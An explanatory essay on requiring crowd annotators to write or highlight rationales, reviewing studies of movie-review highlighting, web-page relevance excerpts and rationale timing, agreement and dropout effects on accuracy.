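# Requiring Annotators to Write Rationales for Their Judgments

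## What a rationale requirement is and what it might change

Data annotation means attaching judgments to items such as documents, images or answers written by a language model. Researchers then use those judgments to train a computer system or evaluate one. The people who make the judgments are called annotators, though they are usually called "workers" on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Most annotation tasks require only the judgment, such as a category, a score or a choice between two options. Some also require a rationale, which is anything the annotator supplies to support the judgment.

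*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from web search. A worker must decide whether a page about the Rooterville Sanctuary is relevant to the search "dogs for adoption". In the simplest version of the task, the worker only picks a label from a four-point scale, in this case "Probably Not Relevant". In another version, the worker must also copy a passage from the page, and this worker copied a line containing "pets, pig, pigs, piggy, piggies, pork". A later worker, who had to explain in words, agreed with the label and wrote that the sanctuary seemed to focus on pigs, although it mentioned dogs.

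The label is the same each time. From the label alone, nobody could tell a worker who read the page from one who clicked at random. The copied line shows where the page mentions pigs. The written sentence adds that the page also mentions dogs, but that the worker thought the mention too minor to count.

An extractive rationale is a passage that the annotator highlights or copies, and a free-text rationale is an explanation in the annotator's own words. One task can collect both. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators read a claim with five pieces of evidence, marked the words that mattered, chose a label for the claim and then briefly explained their choice.

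It matters whether annotators give the rationale before or after the label. Evidence marked beforehand can still influence which label they choose, but an annotator who explains afterwards has to go back and change the label if the evidence points elsewhere. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) points out that dataset builders typically give annotators the correct label and ask only for the supporting words. These rationales may be useful, but they cannot make annotators' judgments more accurate, because the label has already been decided for them.

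### Accuracy, agreement and preference

Accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that match the gold labels, which are reference answers that usually come from an expert. When several annotators label the same item, researchers often take a majority vote, the label that most of them chose. If five annotators work independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. For a requester with money to spend on quality, buying more labels is therefore a strong alternative to buying rationales.

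Raw agreement between annotators is misleading, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 pages, each calls 60 of them relevant, and they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. If each instead calls 90 pages relevant and they still agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

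Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Kutlu and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa for agreement among workers and Cohen's for agreement between workers and the gold labels. By the convention they follow, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. Kappa is undefined when all raters put every item in the same category. In the human checks for *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a language model should apply a user's remembered preferences, two annotators gave the same answer to one question for all 400 items, so observed and chance agreement were both 1 and kappa was zero divided by zero.

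Much annotation for language models consists of preference comparisons. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) explains that the annotator sees two model answers and says which is better by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers to help train or evaluate a language model. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many collection protocols leave the criteria vague and rely on the reward model to learn them from the judgments. Gold labels are also scarce for preferences, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that a true answer often does not exist.

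### How a requirement could improve judgments

One argument for requiring rationales concerns workers who would rather not do the work. Platforms usually pay by the item, so a worker who clicks at random earns more per hour than one who reads. *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) recommended designing tasks so that a believable fake answer takes at least as much effort as an honest one.

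They arrived at this advice after trying a compulsory text box, which did not work. In their first experiment, 58 workers gave 210 ratings to 14 Wikipedia articles and had to write what each article needed. Of the 210 comments, 102 (48.6 percent) were invalid because they had no content, were unconstructive or were pasted from one article to the next. The ratings correlated only weakly with those of Wikipedia administrators (r = 0.50, p = 0.07). In the second experiment, Kittur and colleagues had workers answer four checkable questions before rating: how many references, images and sections the article had, and which four to six keywords summarized it. Invalid comments fell to 2.5 percent, the median time rose from 1:30 to 4:06 minutes, and the correlation rose to 0.66.

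The drop in junk comments is too large to dismiss, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. With only 14 articles, a move from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be chance, and the second experiment also averaged more ratings per article, which tends to raise a correlation by itself. The two experiments also ran one after the other, without random assignment between them. Still, they show that asking annotators to write something that can be checked is a much stronger demand than just asking them to write something.

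Kutlu and colleagues apply the argument to extractive rationales, which are passages workers copy from the page to support their judgments. A worker can correctly count the images on a page and still guess at the judgment itself. A supporting passage has to bear on that judgment, and they expect that finding a plausible one for a random label takes about as much work as judging honestly. A program can also check that the passage appears on the page.

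A rationale requirement might also change annotators' work by making them expect to be checked. Kittur and colleagues suggest that verifiable questions signal to workers that someone will look at their answers. If so, the signal could affect how they work even when nobody checks the answers.

Psychologists have studied this kind of pressure as accountability, and their results are mixed. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reviews experiments in which people who expected to answer for their judgments gave better-calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, accountable people defended earlier decisions more stubbornly or gave weight to cues that carried little information. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his view, the helpful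 kind makes people answerable to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, with no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A crowd task meets some of these conditions, because workers often do not know which answer the requester favours and may see the text box before they choose. It is unclear whether they respect an anonymous requester.

The effect of a rationale requirement may also depend on what the audience grades. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month tournament on geopolitical questions. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their forecasting process, or both. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of the written justifications. On an error scale from 0 (perfect)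 to 2, the pooled forecasts scored 0.33 for the process group and 0.28 for the accuracy group, so forecasters were less accurate when they were accountable only for their process. The experiment does not settle whether being accountable for one's reasoning is better than having no accountability, because the researchers did not randomly assign the group without accountability.

More directly, a rationale requirement makes annotators look for a passage that supports their judgment, and they may find that the text does not support their first impression. Research on how annotators read gives this some indirect support. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked mouse movements to see what annotators read during preference comparisons. Annotators went back to an answer in about half of the trials, and re-reading was associated with higher agreement between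 annotators. Long reading times were associated with lower agreement, probably because hard items take longer. These are correlations, and at most they suggest that going back to the text is a better sign of agreement than spending more time on it.

Finally, a requirement can raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment, by driving some workers away. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, half are careful and right 90 percent of the time, and half are careless and right 50 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy is 70 percent. If a text box makes 30 of the careless workers quit, and the other 70 each label as many items as before with the same accuracy, overall accuracy rises to about 79 percent. That may satisfy a requester who only wants good labels, but a short entry test might filter out careless workers for less money.

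### How it could fail or do harm

Requiring rationales takes more of annotators' time. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with rationales, asked workers to mark all the evidence in documents of 800 to 1,500 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words). Each document took an average of 21 minutes, which was longer than expected, so the pay of $1.50 per document came to about $4.30 an hour. Marking all the evidence is an extreme demand, and giving a two-sentence excerpt takes far less time. Over hundreds of items, the effort of writing could also tire annotators and leave them less attention for the next judgment.

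Adding structure does not guarantee better judgments either. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators either compared two outputs or scored outputs against a rubric, a list of expert-written criteria. Rubric scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes and comparison took 1.92, yet comparisons were better at identifying the outputs that researchers had deliberately made worse. A rubric is not a rationale, but people use both in the hope that spelling out the reasons for a judgment will improve it.

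Workers can also satisfy the requirement with filler. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" (spelling as in the original) attached to 119 of the 1,221 items in one part of CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for answers to commonsense questions. The sentence seemed to be a valid explanation for only one of those 119 items.

The wording of the question makes some difference. In *Investigating Factors Influencing Crowdsourcing Tasks with High Imaginative Load*, Vliegendhart, Larson and colleagues (2011) asked workers to guess which files a group of friends would be sharing. When they asked for a reason about one particular file, they got thoughtful answers. When they asked about the files in general, some workers pasted the same text into every task or wrote things like "That's what people share". Each version had only around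 20 workers, so one or two people could have produced the difference.

Annotators who must write rationales may also come to favour reasons that are easy to state. Kutlu and colleagues asked for two or three sentences because they feared that keyword rationales would encourage workers to call any page relevant if it contained a search term. The risk seems even greater in preference comparisons. An annotator may like one answer for its overall good sense, which is hard to put in a sentence, and then switch to the other because "it has more citations" is easy to type. Whether this happens depends partly on how well people can report the causes of their own choices, which psychologists have studied.

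### Asking for the text and using the text

Requiring annotators to write rationales may improve their labels, even if nobody reads the rationales. The text itself may also be useful, and either benefit can occur without the other. Kutlu and colleagues designed their relevance experiment to isolate the first effect, comparing labels from tasks with and without rationales while ignoring the text workers had copied.

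A requester can use rationales to filter labels, for instance by dropping one whose supporting passage looks nothing like the passages other workers chose. A second worker can review the label with the passage in view, which should be quicker than starting again. A model can train on the passages as well as the labels to learn which parts of a document mattered. Written reasons also help to catch bad annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a dataset of preference comparisons, asked for a justification on 28 percent of annotations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted them in or appeared to write them with AI.

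Over time, the effect of asking for rationales may partly depend on whether anyone uses them. Workers who learn that nobody reads their rationales may stop taking them seriously, and the effect of asking would then fade.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test randomly assigns workers to a version with or without the requirement and tracks who leaves, a step that is easy to neglect. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, asked people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it, and asked again. Explaining seemed to reduce support for gun rights, but the people who stayed had not changed their minds. Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, an article on the research, reports that of 198 participants, nobody quit the group that wrote nothing, while 36 percent quit when asked to explain, and most of those who quit opposed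 gun control.

Dropout can still be uneven when both groups have something to write. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a replication in which many more people quit one writing task than the other. Zhou and Fishbach roughly halved dropout by telling people beforehand why quitting does damage and having them type out a promise to answer open-ended questions.

Any choice of pay can affect a comparison between tasks with and without rationales. If pay per item is equal, workers who are slowed down by writing rationales earn less per hour. Kutlu and colleagues, who paid five cents for either version, acknowledge that some workers may have avoided the rationale task, abandoned it or rushed it. Higher pay for the rationale version might attract different workers. Experimenters can at least keep expected hourly pay comparable and record the time for each item. They also need to follow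 the same workers across tasks, because average times fall when slow workers leave, even if nobody gets faster.

The test also needs a standard for which answer is right. If researchers measure only agreement, a rationale requirement could look successful because annotators all relied on the same easily named feature. One solution is to build pairs in which one answer is worse by design. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges of long video, used such pairs in a check with human annotators, who had to pick an answer and explain the choice in at least 20 words. Their choices matched the intended winner 93 percent of the time. But every annotator had to write an explanation, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

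## Highlighting evidence in movie reviews

The practice of having annotators highlight their reasons goes back at least to an experiment with film reviews by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), described in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted to train a text classifier on fewer labelled documents. They reasoned that highlighting should take little extra effort, since annotators have to read each document anyway, and that a program might learn more from the highlights than from additional labels. They were not trying to make the annotators' own labels more accurate, and their experiment provides almost no evidence about whether highlighting does so.

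### The reviews and the instructions

Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had earlier collected the 2,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, from the Internet Movie Database. They kept only reviews whose writers gave the film a fairly high or fairly low numerical rating, and that rating determined the gold label. Even so, most of the reviews mix praise, criticism and plot summary, and a mostly critical review can end by recommending the film.

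In a positive review, annotators highlighted the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie, and in a negative review, those that would tell someone not to. Examples in the guidelines included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie". Annotators had to mark enough to support the label convincingly, but according to the guidelines, anyone who went back to a paragraph to look for more was probably working too hard. They could also skim plot summaries. This keeps highlighting quick, but it discourages the re-reading that might lead an annotator to change a label.

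One of the authors highlighted 1,800 reviews in this way, marking an average of 8.55 passages per review to support the gold label. All the main classifier results use this one annotator's highlights.

### How long it took

Zaidan and colleagues separately measured annotation time on 150 reviews, split into three sets of 50. Annotators only labelled the reviews in one set, highlighted passages to support labels they already had in another, and did both in the last. Two of the authors did a pilot. Two paid students then worked under more controlled conditions, with the three tasks mixed together so that practice would not favour any one task.

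The table gives the times in minutes per kilobyte of text, because the sets contained different reviews. A typical review was about four kilobytes long.

| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Passages marked per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 0.252 | 0.399 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Second student | 0.112 | 0.505 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| First author | 0.150 | 0.288 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
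| Second author | 0.422 | 1.01 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Zaidan and colleagues conclude that highlighting roughly doubled the time for everyone except the second student. That is a large exception, since there were only four annotators and only two of them were not authors. The second student was also the fastest at labelling alone, taking under half a minute per review. Perhaps this student usually found the verdict by skimming and had to read properly only when asked for highlights, but the data cannot confirm this.

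Labeling a review and highlighting the evidence together was quicker than doing the two tasks separately. The first student's times for the separate tasks add up to 0.65 minutes per kilobyte, against 0.40 for the combined task. Zaidan and colleagues explain that an annotator already has to find some reasons to choose a label, so the only extra work is marking them. The second author, though, saved almost no time (1.05 minutes per kilobyte against 1.01).

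They also regarded film reviews as close to a worst case for added time, since the annotator attaches eight or nine phrases to a single yes-or-no label. They expected rationales to add less time in tasks where the label itself takes more work. Kutlu and colleagues later found that rationales added almost no time for workers experienced in judging web pages.

The four annotators matched the gold label on 92 to 97 percent of reviews, but Zaidan and colleagues give one combined range for labelling with and without highlights. Even separate figures would have been hard to interpret, because with 50 reviews per task, each review changes accuracy by two percentage points, and annotators who are already right 95 percent of the time have little room to improve.

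### How the highlights trained a classifier

The classifier was a simple version of a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and scores a review by adding up the weights of its words. Training looks for weights that put each positive review at 1 or above and each negative review at −1 or below, while keeping the weights small. A label shows whether a review is positive or negative, but not which of its several hundred words make it so. The program can learn this from enough labeled reviews, and highlights help it learn from fewer.

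Zaidan and colleagues took a review and deleted one highlighted passage, which left what they call a contrast example. A review with eight highlighted passages gives eight contrast examples, each with a different passage missing. If the annotator chose well, each contrast example has lost some of the evidence for the label, so the classifier should be less sure of it than of the full review. They wrote this into the training as an additional constraint:

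yᵢ (w · xᵢ − w · vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ (1 − ξᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the full review, vᵢⱼ is the same review without its j-th highlighted passage, and w is the list of word weights, so w · xᵢ and w · vᵢⱼ are the two scores. The label yᵢ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. μ sets how far apart the two scores must be. The last term, ξᵢⱼ, is zero when the constraint holds in full. It can rise above zero, with a penalty, so that one badly chosen highlight does not determine the weights.

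Suppose a positive review has only three words that matter, "enchanting", "romance" and "Paris", and the program gives them weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The score is 1.2, which is high enough, but most of it comes from "Paris", perhaps because a few films set there happened to get good reviews. The annotator highlighted "enchanting". Deleting that word lowers the score by only 0.1, so if μ is 0.5, these weights break the constraint. Weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same score and fit the label equally well, but they also satisfy the constraint, because deleting "enchanting" now lowers the score by 0.7.

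The method required no new software because dividing the constraint by μ gives it the same form as the constraint for an ordinary review. The vector (xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ can then go into the training set as if it were another document with the same label as xᵢ.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 unseen reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlights on only half of the training reviews produced most of this gain, raising accuracy to 91.7 percent.

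It is less clear whether highlighting was a good use of an annotator's time. With 800 reviews, all highlighted, accuracy was 89.3 percent. If highlighting doubles the time per review, those 800 take about as long as 1,600 reviews with labels alone, which gave 88.5 percent. The difference is less than two reviews in the test set, so on that assumption the two options are about even, and someone as slow at highlighting as the second student would have done better to label more reviews. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews looks better, since it gave 89.2 percent in about the time needed to label 1,200. Zaidan and colleagues say they did not establish that more highlights help significantly more than more documents.

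They also tried training on parts of the reviews. Deleting all the highlighted passages from the training reviews made the classifier much worse, so the annotator had evidently found a good share of the useful evidence. Training on the highlighted passages alone was worse still, because the rest of each review also contained useful evidence that the annotator hadn't marked.

In a follow-up, *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) trained a classifier to account for the highlights as well as the labels. It had a separate component for each annotator's highlighting style, such as how long the passages tend to be and whether they stop at punctuation. This used the highlights more effectively than the contrast examples had. If an annotator wrongly labels a positive review as negative but highlights phrases that really are critical, the classifier can still learn that those phrases are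 critical.

Programs may be able to produce the highlights instead of people, at least for film reviews. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that program-generated rationales helped a classifier as much as human ones. Results with more recent models are similar. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a pretrained language model on single sentences from film reviews, and penalized it when the words that most influenced its answer differed from the words people had highlighted. On new sentences from the same source, accuracy was about the same in one typical setting (94.2 percent without highlights and 94.1 with them). On full-length film reviews, which the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 89.8 to 95.5 percent. But accuracy was 95.8 percent when they replaced the human highlights with every word from ready-made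 lists of emotional words.

The baseline of 89.8 varied widely across its three training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and the word lists did less well on artificial sentences that test specific language skills. Still, anyone collecting highlights to train a sentiment classifier should try a word list first, because words like "dull" and "enchanting" are easy to list in advance. Human highlights are harder to replace when the task is to find evidence that a medical treatment worked, because that evidence is not easy to list in advance.

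### Later measurements of time and agreement

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, ran a much larger and better designed test. They randomly assigned 332 online participants to different versions of a task that used the same ten film reviews, including one that asked only for labels. Labelling and highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. Participants who also had to highlight evidence for the label they had not chosen took about 3.8 times as long.

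The reviews were too easy for this experiment to show whether highlighting improves labels. Participants agreed unanimously on six of the ten reviews in every version of the task, and agreement on the other four was also high. Participants also chose the label on one screen and highlighted evidence on the next, so highlighting could not guide their first choice.

Joshi and colleagues compared three versions of the task on Mechanical Turk, using the same 200 sentences from film reviews in each. They used 178 workers in total, with three for each sentence, and paid them by the item. On average, a sentence took 141 seconds to label, 110 seconds to highlight when the worker already had the correct label, and 263 seconds to label and highlight. Requiring highlights thus multiplied the labeling time by about 1.9, close to the doubling reported in 2007. Combining the jobs saved no time here, since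 the two separate tasks add up to 251 seconds.

The absolute times seem too long. The slowest annotator in 2007 labelled an entire review in 104 seconds, so 141 seconds for one sentence probably includes time when workers had the task open but were doing something else. If that extra time was the same in each version, the real ratio is higher than 1.9.

The experiment also gives a rare comparison of labels with and without highlights. Kappa was 0.74 when workers only labelled and 0.70 when they also highlighted. With 200 sentences, a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance, so this is not good evidence that highlighting made agreement worse, but it shows no improvement either. However, Joshi and colleagues had removed low-effort workers. If requiring rationales helps mainly by driving away careless people or making them read, the effect would be hard to see among workers who were already careful.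 The comparison also measures agreement, which is only a proxy for accuracy.

These annotators had to mark only some of the evidence. For *ERASER*, the collection of datasets with rationales, researchers paid people to mark all the evidence in film reviews and medical articles. Two fluent English speakers, hired at $8.50 an hour, spent an average of five minutes on each film review. The 2007 annotators had taken roughly one to four minutes to label a review and mark some passages. Four medical professionals needed 31 minutes for each article reporting a clinical trial, at an average cost of $13.

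Annotators highlighted more text when they spent the extra minutes. Exhaustive highlights covered 19 percent of a film review, compared with 7 to 9 percent for the original ones, and in the medical articles the share rose from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. So a phrase left unhighlighted in the 2007 data is often still evidence. The annotator may have missed it or already marked enough.

None of these times include explaining the task. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* reports that several attempts to recruit annotators online failed because people struggled to open the right link and to understand all the parts of the study. The researchers instead personally instructed two students and one of the authors.

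### The same label for different words

In the 2007 study, people who reached the same judgment about the same easy review only partly agreed on which words to highlight. One might expect closer agreement if highlights recorded how people reach a judgment. Someone else had marked at least part of 91 percent of the first student's passages, but the first student marked the fewest passages, presumably the most obvious ones. Only 42 percent of the second student's passages overlapped with anything the first student had marked, even though a single shared word counted as overlap.

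The two authors used four passages as evidence for opposite judgments. One author highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive. The other wrongly called the review negative and highlighted part of the same passage as evidence. Their highlights do not show why they read it differently.

Sullivan and colleagues found that participants agreed far less about highlights than about labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was close to 1 for labels but about 0.3 for highlights, even among participants with identical instructions. Under the 2007 instructions, a quarter of participants marked less than 9 percent of the words and another quarter marked more than 18 percent.

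Changing how the mouse worked had a large effect on how much participants marked, while changing the wording of the instructions had little. Participants who could drag across a phrase marked a median of 14.2 percent of the words, compared with 5.7 percent for those who had to click each word separately. One review contained the phrase "worst movie I have seen", and every participant in this comparison marked "worst". Half of those who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with 3 of the 18 who had to click. The people who clicked probably marked less because clicking was more tedious, not because they had judged the film on less evidence.

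Highlights for the chosen label also leave out any evidence the annotator saw for the other label. When Sullivan and colleagues asked for that evidence too, participants typically marked about another 4 percent of the words. Most participants marked at least one word as evidence for both labels. For example, a person can mark all of "not very interesting" as criticism and then mark "interesting" as praise.

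*ERASER* reports a much higher figure for movie reviews, a kappa of 0.71. It was calculated by comparing each of two annotators with the majority of the pair, which inflates agreement because each person's own marks are part of the standard. These annotators were also trying to mark all the evidence, which depends less on personal taste than picking the most important phrases.

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* examined whether the differences follow age and ethnicity. The researchers recruited younger and older annotators who were Black, Latino or White, and each of the six groups gave every sentence one label and one set of highlights. Unlike the author who highlighted the reviews in 2007, these annotators chose their own labels. The researchers compared highlights only on sentences that all six groups labeled the same way, so that different labels could not explain different highlights.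 In one dataset of 263 sentences from film reviews, 152 met this condition.

The overlap score for two annotators is twice the number of words they both marked, divided by the total number of words each marked. If one marks three words, the other marks five, and they share two, the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.5. In both the movie reviews and a set of customer reviews, the highlights of younger Black annotators overlapped least with everyone else's. In the movie reviews, this group also marked the fewest words, 25 percent on average compared with 33 percent for younger White annotators, which could by itself lower the score. But in the customer reviews they marked about as much as the average annotator, and their overlap was still the lowest.

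That is some, but not strong, evidence of a real difference between the groups. Each group had only 26 people for the film reviews, and each person highlighted about ten sentences. People vary so much even under identical instructions that a few unusual highlighters could move a group's average.

The same variation between annotators makes it harder for requesters to use highlights to catch careless workers. A rule that drops labels whose highlights look unlike everyone else's would catch random clicking, but it would also remove honest annotators who mark very little or notice a less obvious phrase. Checking only for the few words that nearly everyone marks, such as "worst" in the review above, would be safer, but a careless worker who scans for strong adjectives would still pass.

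## Copying evidence from web pages to support relevance judgments

The film-review experiments could hardly show a gain in accuracy, because annotators already chose the right label almost every time. Judging pages for a search engine is harder. The annotator reads a search query, a short description of what the searcher wants and a web page, then decides whether the page is relevant. Even trained judges often disagree. Kutlu and colleagues point out that Google's very detailed instructions for its raters still include the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times.

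McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested whether workers on Mechanical Turk judge relevance more accurately when they must copy a supporting excerpt from the page. The same four researchers reported the experiment again, with further analysis, in a 2020 article (Kutlu and colleagues). They found that requiring an excerpt made judgments much more accurate and took experienced workers almost no extra time. The gain is probably real, but some of it may have come from careless workers choosing not to do the task.

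### The pages and the tasks

The gold labels came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC's assessors judge pages so that researchers can compare search systems. McDonnell and colleagues took 700 pages covering 43 search topics from TREC's 2009 web evaluation. The assessors had judged 46 percent of these pages not relevant, 24 percent relevant and 30 percent highly relevant.

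Workers chose from four labels: definitely not relevant, probably not relevant, probably relevant and definitely relevant. There was no neutral option, so unsure workers still had to choose between relevant and not relevant. To compare the answers with TREC's three levels, the researchers merged the two "not relevant" labels. For a yes-or-no comparison, they also merged the two "relevant" labels.

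Workers only chose a label in the plain version of the task, while in the rationale version they also copied two or three sentences from the page. Workers had copied too little to be informative when they were given no guidance on length. If the text had not helped them, for example because the searcher wanted maps, they could type a fixed sentence instead, and they did so in about 10 percent of cases. Five workers judged each page in each version, for a total of 3,500 judgments per version.

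The researchers let anyone on the platform take part, with no entry test and no restrictions by country or past record, and they planted no questions with known answers to catch cheats. Their experiment is therefore a better test of whether rationales deter careless work than the film-sentence experiment by Joshi and colleagues, who had removed low-effort workers and found no improvement in agreement.

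### Accuracy when nobody reads the excerpts

To measure the effect of asking, the researchers ignored the excerpts and compared only the labels.

| Measure | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, yes or no | 65% | 80% |
| One worker, three levels | 47% | 64% |
| Majority of five, yes or no | 84% | 92% |
| Majority of five, three levels | 74% | 84% |
| Kappa between workers, yes or no | 0.61 | 0.79 |
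| Kappa between workers, three levels | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Individual workers made about 40% fewer errors on the yes-or-no question when they had to copy an excerpt. Majority voting already corrected many errors, so the requirement prevented fewer errors after a vote, but it still halved the error rate.

Kutlu and colleagues still found the gain after merging the labels "relevant" and "highly relevant", so the requirement did more than help workers tell those two apart.

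They also combined the labels with a more elaborate method, Dawid-Skene, which estimates each worker's reliability and gives reliable workers more weight. This raised the yes-or-no accuracy of the plain labels from 84 to 86 percent but left the rationale labels at 92 percent. They infer that the rationale requirement had already kept out some of the poor work that the method would otherwise have discounted. The inference is reasonable, though the two-point gain represents only 14 of the 700 pages.

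The experiment does not show that a rationale has to be an excerpt. The researchers chose excerpts because a program can check them. One worker asked for a box to type comments in instead. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), workers who judged statements about COVID-19 could justify their answers with copied text or their own words. In 48 percent of justifications they used only text copied from the web page they had chosen as evidence, and in 42 percent only their own words. Accuracy differed little between workers who favored different forms. But the workers chose the form themselves, so the comparison does not show which form would improve judgments more.

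### How long it took

Workers who completed at least 20 tasks eventually averaged 29 seconds per page when they copied an excerpt and 27 seconds when they didn't. In the movie-review study, highlighting had roughly doubled the time. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that people judging relevance already look for the passage that determines their answer, so copying it adds little time. Their workers also copied only one passage per page, while the film annotators marked several phrases in each review.

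Alternatively, the workers may have learned to stop looking early. The researchers expected this to some extent, because people paid by the page have a reason to copy the first plausible passage they see. However, the researchers did not check where on the page the excerpts came from.

Workers were much slower on their first few pages in both versions. Times then fell quickly in the plain version and more slowly in the rationale version, so the requirement added more time for beginners than for experienced workers. Times could have fallen because workers sped up or because the slow ones left. To check, the researchers plotted the first 20 tasks of only those workers who had completed at least 20, and the times still fell.

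However, only 8 percent of workers completed 20 tasks, or about 33 of the 415 people each version attracted on average. Those 33 made about half of the 3,500 judgments. The other 380 or so averaged fewer than five pages each and never got past the slow stage. About 660 of the experienced workers' judgments came from their first 20 pages. On these figures, workers who had already done 20 pages made less than a third of all the judgments.

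The people who stayed for 20 pages are also unlikely to be typical. Pay was five cents a page, or about $6 an hour at 29 seconds per page. Someone who needed a minute to find and copy an excerpt would have earned $3 an hour and had good reason to leave. The two extra seconds therefore describe people who found the task quick enough to be worth doing. Rationales will probably take noticeably longer for a requester who has a small batch or needs many different annotators.

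### Whether the requirement caused the gain

Kutlu and colleagues call the comparison an A/B test, but they do not report randomly assigning workers to the two versions. Careless workers would have had the most reason to avoid or abandon the version that required rationales.

As a rough calculation, if careful workers are right 85 percent of the time and guessers 50 percent, accuracy of 65 percent means that careful workers made about 43 percent of the judgments, and accuracy of 80 percent means that they made about 86 percent. If the requirement did not improve anyone's judgment, roughly seven out of eight guessers would have had to leave to raise accuracy from 65 to 80 percent, assuming everyone who stayed judged proportionally more pages. In the gun-control experiment, 36 percent of people quit when asked to explain their position. If the same share of guessers had left here, accuracy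 would have risen only to about 69 percent.

Departures on that scale would therefore leave most of the gain unexplained. But someone guessing for money on Mechanical Turk can switch to another task at once, and may be much quicker to leave than a survey participant. The researchers do not report how many people opened each version and left without finishing, a number that would help settle this.

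Equal pay may also have put people off the rationale version. The pilot study, which paid ten cents with a rationale and five without, gives some reassurance because it found essentially the same trends, including the gain. But the pilot was small, with 70 pages and eight judgments of each page in each version.

The published accounts of the pay do not quite match. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, reports that the price was cut from ten cents to five after the earlier work. The 2016 and 2020 accounts both give the price in the main experiment as five cents for every version, so the follow-up is probably referring to the pilot. If the main experiment had paid ten cents for rationales, higher pay could explain part of the gain, and the claim that rationales cost almost nothing extra would be wrong.

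Worker experience does not explain why accuracy was higher in the rationale version. Kutlu and colleagues checked this in 2020, using only 43 percent of the data because the rest had been lost. Among workers with fewer than 20 tasks, accuracy was 61.5 percent without excerpts and 74.7 percent with them. Among more experienced workers, it was 63 percent without excerpts and 78.5 percent with them. Experienced workers also did a similar share of the work in each version.

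The surviving data may not be typical, because experienced workers made about three-quarters of its judgments, compared with about half in the full data. The other data was lost after the 2016 publication, so the loss does not affect the main accuracy figures. Experience is also a poor measure of care, since a worker can judge hundreds of pages carelessly.

Because a few people made so many of the 3,500 judgments in each version, those judgments are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The 33 or so most active workers averaged about 53 pages each. If ten of them had guessed in one version while their counterparts in the other were right 80 percent of the time, that alone would have produced a gap of about 4.5 points. A 15-point gap would require a much bigger imbalance.

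Some of the gold labels may also have been out of date. TREC's assessors had judged copies of the pages saved in 2009. Many of these copies had lost their images or layout, so the researchers sent workers to the live pages, some of which had changed. To judge relevance, one of the researchers reviewed 200 of the live pages without seeing the gold labels. These judgments matched the labels 95 percent of the time on the yes-or-no question and 88 percent of the time on a three-level scale, so the labels were still mostly right. Any outdated labels should have lowered measured accuracy in both versions, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy between them.

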